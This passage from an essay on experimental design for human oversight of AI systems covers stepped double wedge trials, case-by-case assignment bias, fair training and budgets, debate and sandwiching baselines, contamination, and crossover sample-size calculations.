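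Wang and Baiocchi add staggered withdrawals and call the result a stepped double wedge. With five time points, the design has ten groups. One always has the aid and one never does. Four start without the aid, gain it at the second, third, fourth or fifth time point, and keep it. The other four start with the aid and lose it at one of those points.

The estimates are differences between group averages at the same time point. At time 3, for example, the unaided average includes the never-aided group and everyone due to start at time 4 or 5, because their experiences have been identical so far. The always-aided average likewise includes everyone due to lose the aid at time 4 or 5. The first-use average comes from the group starting at time 3, and the withdrawal average comes from the group stopping at time 3. Subtracting these averages as in the formulas gives the four effects. Practice at the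 task affects all the groups equally, so it can't be mistaken for an effect of the aid.

The estimates are unbiased if four assumptions hold:

- Assignment to the groups is random.
- One overseer's judgments do not depend on which group their colleagues are in. This fails if people sit together and talk about the aid, in which case whole teams or sites should share a schedule.
- People do not react to the aid before it arrives or goes. Basse and colleagues point out that this can fail when participants know the schedule. A reviewer who knows that the critic will disappear on Friday may start practising without it on Wednesday, so it is better not to announce the switch.
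- The aid affects the outcome only by changing the overseer's decision. This is automatic when the outcome is accuracy. It would be false for time per case, since an aid can speed people up without changing a single verdict, and researchers should then define the effects directly in terms of time.

Some participants also drop out of long studies. In a two-wave study that Trattner describes, 474 of 552 participants came back after about eight days. If the people who struggle most without the aid are the most likely to quit, the never-aided group will look better than it should by case 200, even though participants were assigned at random.

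Wang and Baiocchi prove a theorem about how many people to put in each group. It gives the minimax allocation, which keeps the total expected squared error of the estimates as low as possible in the worst case. The general formulas are recursive, but with only two time points they reduce to something simple. There are four groups, and each should be proportional to the square root of the number of effects it helps to estimate. The never-aided group appears in three effects (immediate, global and skilling), the always-aided group in two, the starters in two and the stoppers in one. The proportions are therefore √3 : √2 : √2 : 1. With 100 people, this gives:

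| Group | Time 1 | Time 2 | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never aided | No aid | No aid | About 31 |
| Always aided | Aid | Aid | About 25 |
| Starting | No aid | Aid | About 25 |
| Stopping | Aid | No aid | About 18 |

The rounded numbers add up to 99, and the hundredth person can go into either group of 25. The never-aided group is the largest because three of the four effects use it as their baseline. If only the global and skilling effects matter, a researcher can use the same reasoning to drop the starters, and the best split becomes about 41 never aided, 29 always aided and 29 stopping.

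The number of groups is always twice the number of time points, so treating each of 200 cases as its own time point would need at least 400 people, one per group. A more realistic plan would divide the work into four blocks of 50 cases, which makes eight groups. The "first use" score would then cover someone's first 50 aided cases, during which they may already begin to habituate. Scoring only the first few cases after each switch avoids this but leaves fewer judgments to average.

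It is important to compare groups this way instead of fitting one constant effect to the whole study. *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2021) examines the ordinary stepped wedge, where everyone starts untreated and eventually switches to the treatment. Analysts usually assume that the treatment's effect reaches its full size at once and then stays constant. The paper shows that if the effect instead changes with time since the switch, the usual estimate is a weighted sum of the effects at each time since the switch, and some of the weights can be negative.

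Their formula can give later effects negative weight, even in a small trial. With three groups that switch at different times, four measurements, and half the variance in the group averages due to lasting differences between groups, the weights are about 1.07 for the effect in the first period of use, 0.14 for the second and −0.21 for the third. Suppose an AI critic has no effect on someone's accuracy in the first period of use, but raises it by 2 points in the second and 6 in the third. The standard analysis would on average report that the critic lowers accuracy by about 1 point, even though it never does any harm.

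### Why assigning the aid case by case misleads

A cheaper option is to toss a coin before each case to decide whether the overseer sees the aid. As in a crossover, each person serves as their own control. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, for instance, a judge deciding on pretrial release saw a risk score for even-numbered cases but not for odd-numbered ones.

Some trials give each overseer the aid on only some cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that these trials show how people behave under a partial rollout, which may differ from how they would behave if they always had the aid. For example, a judge who sees a score on only half the cases may ignore it altogether to treat all defendants consistently.

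In the constructed example, the measured effect can have the wrong sign for a team choosing between always and never using the aid. If the influence of earlier use is proportional to the share of earlier cases that had the aid, then by case 200 coin tosses have put everyone about halfway between no use and constant use. Their accuracy is then about 80% on aided cases, halfway between 81% with no earlier use and 79% with constant use. On unaided cases it is about 78.5%, halfway between 80% and 77%. The measured effect is a gain of 1.5 points, even though a team that always had the aid would do 1 point worse than a team that never did.

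Wang and Baiocchi calculate the error for three simple models of how people adapt. All three assume that the aid does not change unaided judgments, so they cover only habituation. I used their formulas to calculate the figures below for a long trial where the aid is right 75% of the time and appears on half the cases, and where past exposure can shift an overseer's chance of agreeing with it by at most 20 percentage points.

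| How overseers adapt | What changes with exposure | Error in the estimated global effect |
|---|---|---|
| Growing over-reliance | They agree with the aid more often, whether it is right or wrong | 5 points too low |
| Alert fatigue | They agree less often as they see it make mistakes | 1.25 points too high |
| Calibration | They agree more when it is right and less when it is wrong | 10 points too low |

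The error from alert fatigue is small here because only a quarter of the recommendations are wrong, so agreement falls by 5 points even under constant use. In the model, overseers must also discover the aid's mistakes before the next case, which rarely happens in oversight work. The error from calibration is the largest because people learn when to trust the aid by using it constantly, and they learn only half as much in a trial that shows it half the time.

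The model of over-reliance assumes that overseers agree with the aid equally often when it is right and when it is wrong. If the aid beats chance, this means that no overseer can be more accurate than the aid and that more agreement always improves accuracy, so the "over-reliance" is beneficial. The model poorly describes cases where people are more accurate than the aid, such as the hard cases in the fact-checking study, where adopting the AI's verdict a random 30% of the time would lower raters' accuracy by 2.6 points. If constant use had that effect, but seeing the verdict half the time led raters to adopt it in only 15% of the cases where it appeared, a case-by-case trial would measure a loss of 1.3 points, so the design can understate harm as easily as benefit.

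Raji and Liu reach similar conclusions about the decisions themselves. If people follow an aid more the more they see it, case-by-case assignment underestimates its effect on what they decide. If people have a limited capacity to respond to warnings, and each warning makes them less responsive to the next, case-by-case assignment overestimates the effect. When Raji and Liu simulated several judges using the Wisconsin data, changing how often each judge saw the score altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. Because the simulated judges are programmed to follow the model, these results illustrate how large the problem could be but don't measure it.

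The researchers who ran the Wisconsin trial tested whether earlier cases influenced later ones and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that this test could not have found the problem, because it reshuffled the order of the aided and unaided cases but left the judge's overall exposure to the aid at about half. In their models, the overall exposure is what matters. They propose randomizing people as well as cases, so that some overseers always get the aid and others never do. This requires a good number of people in each group, because with only two judges any difference between them would look like an effect of the aid.

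### What existing trials did and what the better design costs

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithm-assisted decisions published between January 2023 and June 2026. Participants in every trial used the aid more than once, but only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the aid was withdrawn. Researchers randomized people in 189 trials and individual decisions in 52. The median trial had 89 participants who made 28 decisions each, which is enough to learn about novices but reveals little about how someone will perform at case 200.

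The count of 51 is approximate. The AI research tool Elicit searched for and screened the papers, and one person checked the data it extracted. That person corrected Elicit's answer on repeated use for 36 trials, in both directions. More than half of the trials were in medicine, and three quarters took place in artificial settings rather than real work. But even if the true count were twice as high, most trials would still have treated people's responses to an aid as fixed.

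One reason may be that the double wedge needs many participants. In the two-period version with 100 people, only about 57 have the histories needed to estimate the global effect in the second period. The standard error is a third larger than in a parallel-group trial with 50 people always aided and 50 never aided, so matching that trial's precision would take about 179 people. The smaller effects are even harder to detect. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the skilling effect is about 3 points, as large as the effect itself in the constructed example.

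Anyone who needs only the global effect should therefore run the parallel-group trial, which estimates it without bias and makes use of every overseer. Choosing between the double wedge and case-by-case assignment is harder, because case-by-case assignment is biased but much less noisy. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing over-reliance, the double wedge had the smaller overall error only above about 175 overseers when past exposure had a strong influence, 833 when it was moderate and 3,678 when it was weak. Under alert fatigue, it had the smaller error only when the influence was strong and there were more than about 5,800 overseers. Most oversight studies are far smaller than this.

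But these simulations compare the designs only on the global effect averaged over the whole trial. Case-by-case assignment can't separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects unless the researcher makes strong assumptions about how people adapt. If researchers worry that reviewers will stop checking, or will be unable to manage alone, a noisy estimate of the effect they care about is more useful than a precise estimate of a different one. A small team could also use fewer time points, or leave out the groups it doesn't need.

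Wang and Baiocchi's framework also assumes that the algorithm gives a single recommendation and stays the same throughout the trial. An AI critic that writes paragraphs doesn't fit the first assumption, but the four comparisons still make sense for it as long as researchers use one frozen version with the same settings. If the developer updates the critic at case 100, an "always aided" overseer at case 200 has spent 100 cases with each version, and the habituation effect combines the effect of getting used to the aid with the effect of the update.

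## Making training, time and baselines fair

The estimand specifies who the overseers should be and how much experience they should have. Researchers then have to decide what to hold equal across methods, because they can't equalise everything. If groups train for the same number of hours, they will usually end up with different levels of skill, and if they judge the same number of cases, they will usually take different amounts of time. Each option favours some methods over others, so researchers should choose based on the decision the study will inform.

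### Equal training time or equal skill

Suppose method A is a simple rating scale and method B involves questioning an AI critic, which takes longer to learn. After one hour of training, people judge 75% of cases correctly with A and 70% with B. After five hours, they judge 76% correctly with A and 80% with B. A study with one hour of training would favour A, and it is the right study for a company that hires raters for an afternoon. A company that employs permanent reviewers needs the five-hour study, which would favour B.

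Equal training time favours methods that are familiar or easy to learn. An alternative is to train each participant until they reach a set level of performance, however long it takes. This favours methods that are hard to learn, because the scores no longer reflect the extra training they need. Researchers who use this approach should report training hours as a separate result.

Before the study begins, overseers should have to show that they can use the method, for example that they know the rating categories or can get the critic to produce its evidence. If they instead have to reach 80% accuracy, the groups will start out almost equally accurate, and it will be hard to show that either method makes people more accurate. Researchers should also check whether people's scores have stopped rising, because an overseer who passes the test while still improving will bring a practice effect into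 the study. *Assessment of learning curves in complex surgical interventions* treats reaching the required standard and levelling off as separate conditions, since a surgeon can level off below the standard or still be improving when a trial starts.

A set standard can also change who takes part. Suppose half the trainees would score 65% with either method, A or B, and the other half would score 75%. If everyone passes the course for A but only the stronger half passes the harder course for B, the study will report 70% for A and 75% for B. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because people drop out after they are assigned. Researchers can avoid the error by also testing those who fail and including their scores.

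### Unequal skill in surgical trials

Surgeons have argued for decades about whether to evaluate a new technique before they have mastered it. Cook's (2009) review of surgical trials, *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis*, describes a randomised comparison of two operations for stomach cancer in which the newer one, D2, led to more complications. Critics replied that the surgeons were still learning D2, so the trial had not shown how well it could work. But if researchers wait until everyone has mastered a technique, a randomised trial may no longer be possible. Cook cites "Buxton's law", which says that it is always too early for a rigorous evaluation until suddenly it is too late. By then surgeons have made up their minds and won't let chance decide which operation a patient gets. Waiting is also a problem when evaluating an AI critic, because the developer may replace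 it before reviewers have mastered it.

A common compromise is to set an entry requirement. One hernia trial that Cook describes admitted only surgeons who had done ten keyhole repairs and then another five under supervision. The protocol for a hip fracture trial, *Fixation using alternative implants for the treatment of hip fractures (FAITH)*, recommended at least 25 relevant procedures over a surgeon's career and five in the year before the trial. These numbers are mostly guesses. *A Questionnaire Elicitation of Surgeons' Belief about Learning within a Surgical Trial* notes that researchers may have little or no data to justify a particular threshold.

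Training before a trial may not be enough either. In a trial of cleft palate repair with 26 surgeons and 521 infants, the organisers taught the technique in advance. *Investigating the presence of surgical learning in the Timing of Primary Surgery* found that surgeons new to the technique still kept getting faster until they had done about 30 operations. The rate of fistulas, a complication of the repair, stayed stable. Only two surgeons were new to the technique, which is too few to make 30 a general rule. Still, the result is a warning for anyone who plans to count judgments per hour, since people may keep getting faster long after their accuracy has settled.

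In an ordinary surgical trial, each surgeon performs both operations. *All-arthroscopic versus mini-open repair of small or moderate-sized rotator cuff tears*, the protocol for a shoulder surgery trial, explains that this can be unfair because of differential expertise bias. Patients tend to do better when they get the operation their surgeon knows best, so if most surgeons know the old operation better, it will have an advantage.

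Expertise-based randomisation avoids asking people to use a method they have less practice with. In surgical trials, researchers randomly assign each patient to a surgeon who is already skilled in one of the operations being compared and performs only that one. In an oversight study, they would randomly assign each case either to a reviewer who already works with an AI critic or to one who already works without it.

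*A systematic review of the use of an expertise-based randomised controlled trial* (Cook, Elders and colleagues, 2015) found 43 expertise-based medical trials. In the typical trial that reported the figure, 92% of patients received the full treatment assigned to them, perhaps partly because nobody has to perform an operation they dislike. *Surgeons' and methodologists' perceptions of utilising an expertise-based randomised controlled trial design* points out that surgeons in ordinary trials may switch to the procedure they prefer. A reviewer who distrusts an AI critic could similarly ignore it.

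The disadvantage is that the method is now confounded with the people using it. Random assignment makes the two sets of cases alike, but not the two groups of reviewers. If the most careful reviewers were the first to adopt the critic, their carefulness will make the critic look more effective than it is.

Even without such a pattern, the groups are often too small for individual differences to balance out. The trials that Cook and colleagues reviewed had a median of six practitioners in one group and five in the other. If reviewers' individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between groups of that size has a standard error of about 6 points, and having each person judge more cases does not reduce it. Only two of the 43 trials accounted for variation between practitioners in their analysis, and only 12 stated what counted as expertise for both treatments.

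Eight of the trials dealt with the systematic part of the problem by randomly assigning the practitioners to a treatment as well. Randomly assigning practitioners is usually better for oversight studies, because people can learn to use an AI critic in hours or days, while surgeons may need years to learn an operation. Using existing experts is better when the skill takes too long to teach within a study.

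### Labels, minutes and money

Once the overseers are trained, researchers have to decide how much work each method gets. Suppose they compare two methods on 100 cases. With method A, a specialist spends one minute on each case and is right 70% of the time. With method B, a non-specialist spends three minutes on each case with an AI critic and is right 76% of the time. If each method gets one judgment per case, B is more accurate.

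But B has taken 300 minutes and A only 100. In 300 minutes, A could have three specialists judge every case and take the majority verdict. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%, so A wins. But if specialists cost $90 an hour and non-specialists $30, one judgment costs $1.50 with either method, and B is ahead again.

| Budget for 100 cases | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B |
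|---|---|---|
| 100 labels | 70% | 76% |
| 300 minutes | 78.4% | 76% |
| $150 | 70% | 76% |

This result depends on the specialists making independent mistakes. If they all get the same 30 cases wrong, voting doesn't improve accuracy and B wins on every budget. In practice, the benefit of combining judgments varies a lot between tasks. When Bowman and colleagues combined the answers of four unaided people, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy on exam questions rose from 57.2% to 66.0%. On questions about a long story that participants had no time to read in full, it rose only from 48.6% to 50.0%. Researchers can collect several judgments on a sample of cases to find out how much combining them helps on their own task.

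Pay can also affect how overseers work. With a fixed fee per judgment, overseers using the slower method earn less per hour and have a reason to rush. Hourly pay removes this incentive but doesn't reward care. A third option is to let overseers decide how long to spend and charge them for the time.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the first successful tests of debate with human judges. Its 19 participants, mostly students from New York University's debate team, took turns as judges and debaters. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a short story that only the debaters had read. In the baseline condition, called consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their decisions and competed on a leaderboard. Their scores depended on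 the probability they assigned to the right answer, with a small penalty for each extra round they requested.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and debates needed fewer rounds (2.7 against 4.0). Michael and colleagues therefore describe debates as 68% of the length of consultancies, but this is only true when length is measured in rounds. The experts wrote about 1,319 characters per round in debates and 1,004 in consultancies, or roughly 3,560 and 4,020 in total, so debates were 89% as long in characters. Debates also needed two people to read the story instead of one. None of this matters much if AI systems do the debating and human reading time is negligible, but a researcher who claims that a method is efficient should say whose time it saves.

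### Instructions and feedback

Giving everyone identical instructions can be unfair, because good advice for one method can be useless for another. Michael and colleagues held regular sessions to discuss what had gone wrong, and they advised consultancy judges to demand a lot of evidence and ask the consultant to disprove the other answer. A debate judge needs this advice less, because the opposing debater has an incentive to supply the missing evidence. Instructions written for debates would have put consultancy judges at an unnecessary disadvantage.

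Separate instructions let each method work at its best, but researchers may put more thought into the instructions for the method they invented. A reasonable compromise is to give everyone the same written definitions of the task and of a correct answer, then add advice for each method after the same number of pilot rounds. Ideally, someone who expects the baseline to win would write the advice for it.

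Feedback raises the same problem. Michael and colleagues showed judges the right answer after every session because they wanted to know how well people judge debates once they have learned from their mistakes. They acknowledge that overseers of a real system may not get such feedback. Its absence could matter a great deal, since in the experiment by Milička and colleagues on spotting AI text, only the people who received immediate feedback improved.

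The judges also had unequal practice with the two methods. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but only developed the consultancy baseline in June. When the regular feedback sessions started, participants were experienced at judging debates but still getting used to consultancy, which would favour debate. But the consultancy judges had already spent months on this kind of question, while the debate results include people's first attempts. Debate's 10-point lead remained statistically significant, though only just (p = 0.0487), after the researchers adjusted for differences between individual judges. They did not adjust for each judge's amount of practice, so it is hard to say how much of the lead comes from debate itself.

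### Choosing the baseline

A method can look excellent or useless depending on what researchers compare it with. The history of "sandwiching" illustrates this. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues first tested it in 2022. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts check the results only at the end. The non-experts are in the position everyone may eventually be in with more capable systems, except that experts can still tell them whether they succeeded.

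Bowman and colleagues simplified their experiment by using exam questions with known answers, so they didn't need experts, and by letting people chat with the model but not retrain it. The assisted participants scored 75.4%, beating both the model and unaided people, but the size of their lead over the model depends on how the researchers prompted it. The model scored 57.2% when they only asked it the question, 61.9% when they first showed it five solved examples, and 65.6% when it also wrote out its reasoning 20 times and a second model picked the best attempt. The lead therefore ranged from about 18 points down to about 10. Researchers comparing people with a model should put as much effort into getting good answers from the model as into helping the people.

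The human baseline also depended on which participants were counted. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant who scored 84% without help, because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. Including that person would have raised the unaided average from 57.2% to 62.6%. The exclusion makes sense for testing oversight by non-experts, but it would be misleading in a study of whether an ordinary workforce needs the assistant.

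Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, doubted that the participants had overseen the model in any useful sense. The participants may have just answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. This strategy would score higher than either the people or the model alone, but it would stop helping once the model knew everything the people did. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants were right less often on exam questions where they had exchanged more than one message with the model. This fits their explanation, but it could also be because people ask more about questions they find hard.

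They then ran two experiments on subjects that most people know little about: law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions before and after chatting with an OpenAI model. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. All 192 got advice based on the strategies that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants.

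People's accuracy rose 16 points, from 55% unaided before the chat to 71% after it. This was still 4 points below the 75% they would have scored by simply accepting the model's answers, a statistically significant difference. People who had read both arguments did no better overall, at 73% against 69%. They did better when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

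The participants had spent only about seven minutes on each question, so the second experiment gave people much more time. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, were told that it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could look into to check its answer. Freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so people could have done just as well by accepting all of them without doing any research, which took each person about 16 hours.

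This null result is fairly precise, since the margin of error allows an average gain of only about 1 point. But it concerns one rather weak kind of help. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead to useful research.

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who did the research without any AI help, and their average score was 73% too. This doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the group was small (its true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 82%) and wasn't randomly assigned. The result is still a reason to be careful about what "unaided" means. Bowman's unaided participants were not allowed to search the web, although most real reviewers could.

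Recchia and colleagues changed the conditions partway through their second experiment. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did significantly worse than those without it (72% against 74%). For the second wave of 39, the researchers added a bonus of $15 for each correct answer and rewrote the instructions, and people with the list no longer did worse (75% against 74%). The researchers also changed whether people should start their 20-minute timer before or after reading the question and any list. Starting it before reading penalises the group with more to read. Any of these changes could explain the difference between the waves, but so could chance, because the gap between the groups moved by 3 or 4 points, with a standard error of about 2.

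These results may not conflict with the success of debate, because the baselines were different. Debate was compared with a consultant who is wrong half the time, which makes for a deliberately bad adviser. Recchia and colleagues compared their methods with "open consultancy", in which the model argues for the answer it prefers and is mostly right.

The data from Michael and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this matters. Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, so judges were right in about 60% of those sessions, and an overall accuracy of 74% implies about 88% with honest consultants. If consultants were honest in a share *r* of sessions, and judges behaved as before, accuracy would be:

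60 + 28*r* percent

With *r* at 75%, consultancy would reach 81%, and debate's lead would shrink from 10 points to 3. If *r* were above about 86%, consultancy would be ahead. These figures are only illustrative, because judges would probably trust a mostly honest consultant more, which would make them more accurate when it was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Still, the figures suggest debate is most valuable against an adviser that is often wrong or deceptive. Researchers should report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and where it was wrong, so readers can work out the result for the error rate they expect.

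AI judges are another possible baseline. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, while AI judges with human-like personas were right 78.5% of the time. But the 78.5% comes from a setting where the debaters knew the AI judge's persona and could tailor their arguments to it, which they couldn't do for the human judges. It is fairer to compare the human judges with the AI judges whose personas the debaters didn't know, who were right 77.3% of the time.

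### Keeping conditions fair during the study

Even well-matched groups can become less comparable once a study begins. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run experiments on how access to AI affects human performance. The interviews record practitioners' experience, mostly from the United States, so they show what tends to go wrong but not how much it changes the results.

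One concern was AI literacy, meaning how well participants can already use AI tools. An interviewee from an AI company said complete novices might show little benefit from a model but could do much better after six months of learning about such tools. AI literacy matters more for a method that involves chatting with a critic than for a rating scale. The interviewees suggested measuring people's experience before the study, splitting people at each level evenly between the groups, and giving everyone introductory training.

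Participants' expectations can also affect the results. Reviewers know when they are talking to an AI system, so researchers can't use a placebo as they would in a drug trial. Reviewers who expect the system to help may try harder or trust it more. Researchers can at least keep the people who score the results from knowing which method produced them, and they should describe both methods to participants in neutral terms, without saying which one is new. But if the aim is to predict the tool's effect when a company introduces it, some of this enthusiasm is part of that effect, at least until it wears off.

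Contamination occurs when people in the group without AI use it anyway. This is easier than getting an experimental drug, since they only have to open another browser tab. Bonuses for correct answers make it more likely, because people can earn them by cheating. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses the aid and benefits as much as the group given it, a true effect of 5 points will look like 4. Colleagues in different groups can also share what they have learned. The interviewees recommended scheduling the groups at different times, blocking websites or lending people restricted laptops. Some offered an amnesty at the end, so that participants could admit to cheating without losing their pay. Recchia and colleagues had their freelancers record their screens.

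The AI model may also change during a study. One interviewee noticed that a supposedly unchanged model had begun to refuse more requests, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If every group encounters the change at the same time, the comparison is still fair, but the results describe a changing system rather than a particular version. If one group does most of its work before the change and the other after it, the effect of the update will look like a difference between the methods. Scheduling groups at different times to prevent contamination makes this more likely, so it is only safe if the model stays the same. Researchers should get the provider to guarantee a fixed version for the whole study, or run a model whose weights they hold. They should also record the model's settings, system prompt and safety filters, since a change to any of these can alter the help people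 receive.

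## Separate groups or the same people under every method

After settling the training, budget and baseline, researchers have to decide whether each overseer will use one method or all of them. In the example below, a crossover, where each overseer uses every method, needs 40 participants, while separate groups need 196. But the smaller sample depends on an assumption about carryover that is often doubtful when people learn.

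### How many people each design needs

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point difference in accuracy between two methods (80% power), using the usual two-sided 5% significance threshold. Overseers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the same person's scores in two periods have a correlation of 0.6.

Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, give the standard formula for the number of people in each of two separate groups:

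*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With σ = 10 and δ = 4, each group needs 98 people, or 196 in all. (In simulations, Borm and colleagues found that the formula falls slightly short and that one more person per group fixes it. The figures here leave out that correction.)

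Researchers can reduce this number by giving everyone the same unaided test before assigning them to a method. If scores on this test have a correlation of 0.6 with later scores, they predict 0.6², or 36%, of the variance in the later scores. An analysis of covariance, which adjusts each final score for the baseline score, removes that part and leaves 64%. Each group then needs 98 × 0.64, or 63 people, for a total of 126. Subtracting the baseline from the final score instead would take 79 people per group. When the correlation is below 0.5, subtracting requires more people than ignoring the baseline.

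In a crossover, each person provides a difference between their two scores. The variance of that difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation, so here it is 2 × 100 × 0.4 = 80. The total number of people is:

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 80 / 4² = 39.2

This rounds up to 40, with 20 people in each order. Li and colleagues explain that this design needs fewer people for two reasons. Using everyone twice halves the number from 196 to 98, and comparing people with themselves reduces it further by removing most of the variation between them.

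| Correlation between a person's scores | Separate groups | Separate groups with a baseline test | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 196 | 190 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 196 | 166 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 196 | 126 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 196 | 72 | 20 |

The correlation matters a great deal, but researchers often have to guess it. Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues note in *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments* that few software engineering researchers have reported it. It depends partly on how many cases each person judges. If someone's true accuracy is 75%, their measured accuracy will vary by about 6 percentage points through luck alone when they judge 50 cases, and by about 14 when they judge 10. This noise lowers the correlation, so a value of 0.6 is plausible with about 50 cases per period but too optimistic with 10. A pilot study is the best way to estimate the correlation.

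Researchers can also easily confuse the number of participants per group with the total. *The effect of aqueous extract of Iranian oak (Quercus brantii)*, a crossover trial in patients with an inherited blood disorder, started from 77 patients for a parallel trial, halved that, and adjusted for a correlation of 0.2 and for dropouts to reach 35. But with the effect and standard deviation it reports, the formula gives about 77 patients *per group*, so the crossover apparently needed around 60 patients even before allowing for dropouts.

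The total cost also depends on the number of sessions. If the baseline test is as long as a full period, the 126-person design takes 252 sessions, compared with 196 for separate groups without a baseline and 80 for the crossover. The baseline test then saves money over separate groups without one only if recruiting and training a person costs more than 80% as much as running a session. A shorter test would cost less but predict later scores less well.

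### The assumption behind the smaller number

The figure of 40 is based on the assumption that carryover is negligible, apart from the practice people would get from either method. Dwan and colleagues say that a crossover with two methods and two periods can neither detect carryover with adequate power nor adjust for it. Researchers therefore have to justify the assumption using what they know about the methods.

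The 126-person design doesn't need this assumption, because everyone takes the baseline test before using either method. It saves nearly half as many participants as the crossover does, so it's a good choice when carryover is a serious worry.

Drug trials usually deal with carryover by leaving a gap, called a washout, between periods so that the first drug can leave the body. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) point out in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* that this is often impossible with tools and techniques, since people would have to unlearn them. They reviewed 67 crossover experiments from papers that cited a set of guidelines for analysing such designs. The guidelines recommend including carryover in the statistical model, but only about 3% of the experiments did so.

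Small budgets probably explain much of the crossover's popularity. The median experiment in that review had 21 participants. With the standard deviation and correlation assumed above, a crossover with 21 people could reliably detect a difference of about 5.5 points, while an experiment that split them into separate groups would need a difference of about 12 points. Few oversight methods differ by that much, so a small team may feel it has to choose between a crossover and no study. But if the carryover is large, the crossover will give a precise but biased estimate of the difference between the methods.

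### When repeated use suits the question

In *Within-Subjects Designs* (1976), the psychologist Anthony Greenwald set out criteria for choosing between separate groups and the same people under every method. His criteria still apply well to oversight studies. They include practice, sensitization, carryover, and how closely the study matches the setting researchers want to learn about.

The right design depends first on how much practice the overseers should have. If researchers want to study people with almost no practice, they need separate groups, because everyone in a crossover has practised before they reach the second method. If they want to study highly practised people, they can train everyone until scores stop rising and then run a crossover. For studying how the difference between methods changes with practice, Greenwald recommends keeping each person on one method and testing them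 at several stages.

Sensitization means that people notice the contrast between methods and respond to it. List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, describes an experiment by Uri Gneezy in which people judged a salesman who lied about a car's condition. When the lie cost the buyer $250, 36% of people who saw only that version called it very unfair, compared with 18% of those who also saw a version where the lie cost $1,000. An overseer who has just used a slow debate procedure might likewise rate an ordinary AI critic as effortless. Sensitization is more of a problem for ratings of workload or trust than for accuracy, though participants' expectations can affect accuracy too.

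Greenwald suggests disguising the change where possible. Researchers comparing two versions of an AI critic could put both in the same interface and switch between them without a visible sign, but they couldn't disguise a switch from rating to debate.

Greenwald considers carryover tolerable if the effects of a method fade and researchers can leave enough time between periods. List adds that during a long gap, participants may drop out and other things may change. For example, raters in an oversight study might spend a month using a better AI model at home.

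Finally, the study should resemble the work. If a company will give its reviewers an AI critic for only some cases, a study in which people switch between working with and without it is more realistic. If reviewers will use one tool all day, separate groups are closer to reality. MIT's *Experiment Design* (2018), a course reading on testing interfaces, also makes this point about separate groups. But Greenwald warns against treating separate groups as automatically more valid, because using only one method is also a context that people adapt to.

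Some comparisons rule out repeated use, or at least make it very hard to defend:

- **A method teaches a lasting skill.** Athabasca University's *Advantages and Disadvantages of Within-Subjects Designs* gives the example of deep breathing, which people may keep doing after researchers tell them to stop. An AI critic can have the same effect on reviewers.
- **A method reveals the answers.** If overseers see the correct verdict after each case, they learn what the researchers count as correct. New cases prevent them from reusing a particular verdict, but not from applying the general lesson.
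- **The methods require conflicting habits.** MacKenzie uses the example of keyboards with different layouts, where skill with one interferes with the other. Two review tools that use the same key for "approve" and "reject" would cause similar trouble.
- **A method gives away something about the agent.** After a debate exposes an AI system as a confident liar, the overseer can't go back to trusting it as a newcomer would.

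Reversing the order for half the participants doesn't solve these problems if one method leaves more behind than the other.

### Rotating the cases

In a crossover, an overseer who judges the same case twice may remember the verdict, or at least the suspicious line of code, so the second judgment is partly a test of memory. The simplest solution is to use different cases in each period.

Those cases then have to rotate across methods. Suppose the share of overseers who judge a case correctly has a standard deviation of 20 points from case to case. Two random sets of 50 cases will typically differ in average difficulty by about 4 points, as much as the effect the researchers hope to detect. If everyone judges the first set with A and the second with B, this difference will look like a difference between the methods, and recruiting more people won't help. If half the participants instead use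 B for the first set and A for the second, each method covers both sets and the difference cancels out.

The analysis should take the rotation into account. Pollatsek and Well (1995), in *On the use of counterbalanced designs in cognitive research*, found that researchers rarely do this well and lose statistical power as a result. In the example, suppose one set is 5 points easier. The apparent gain from B will be 5 points too high for people who judge the easier set with B, and 5 points too low for those who judge it with A. The average is still right, but an analysis that ignores the sets will treat this variation as noise. The variance of the differences then rises from 80 to 105, and the study needs 52 people instead of 40.

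### Why cases count as a sample

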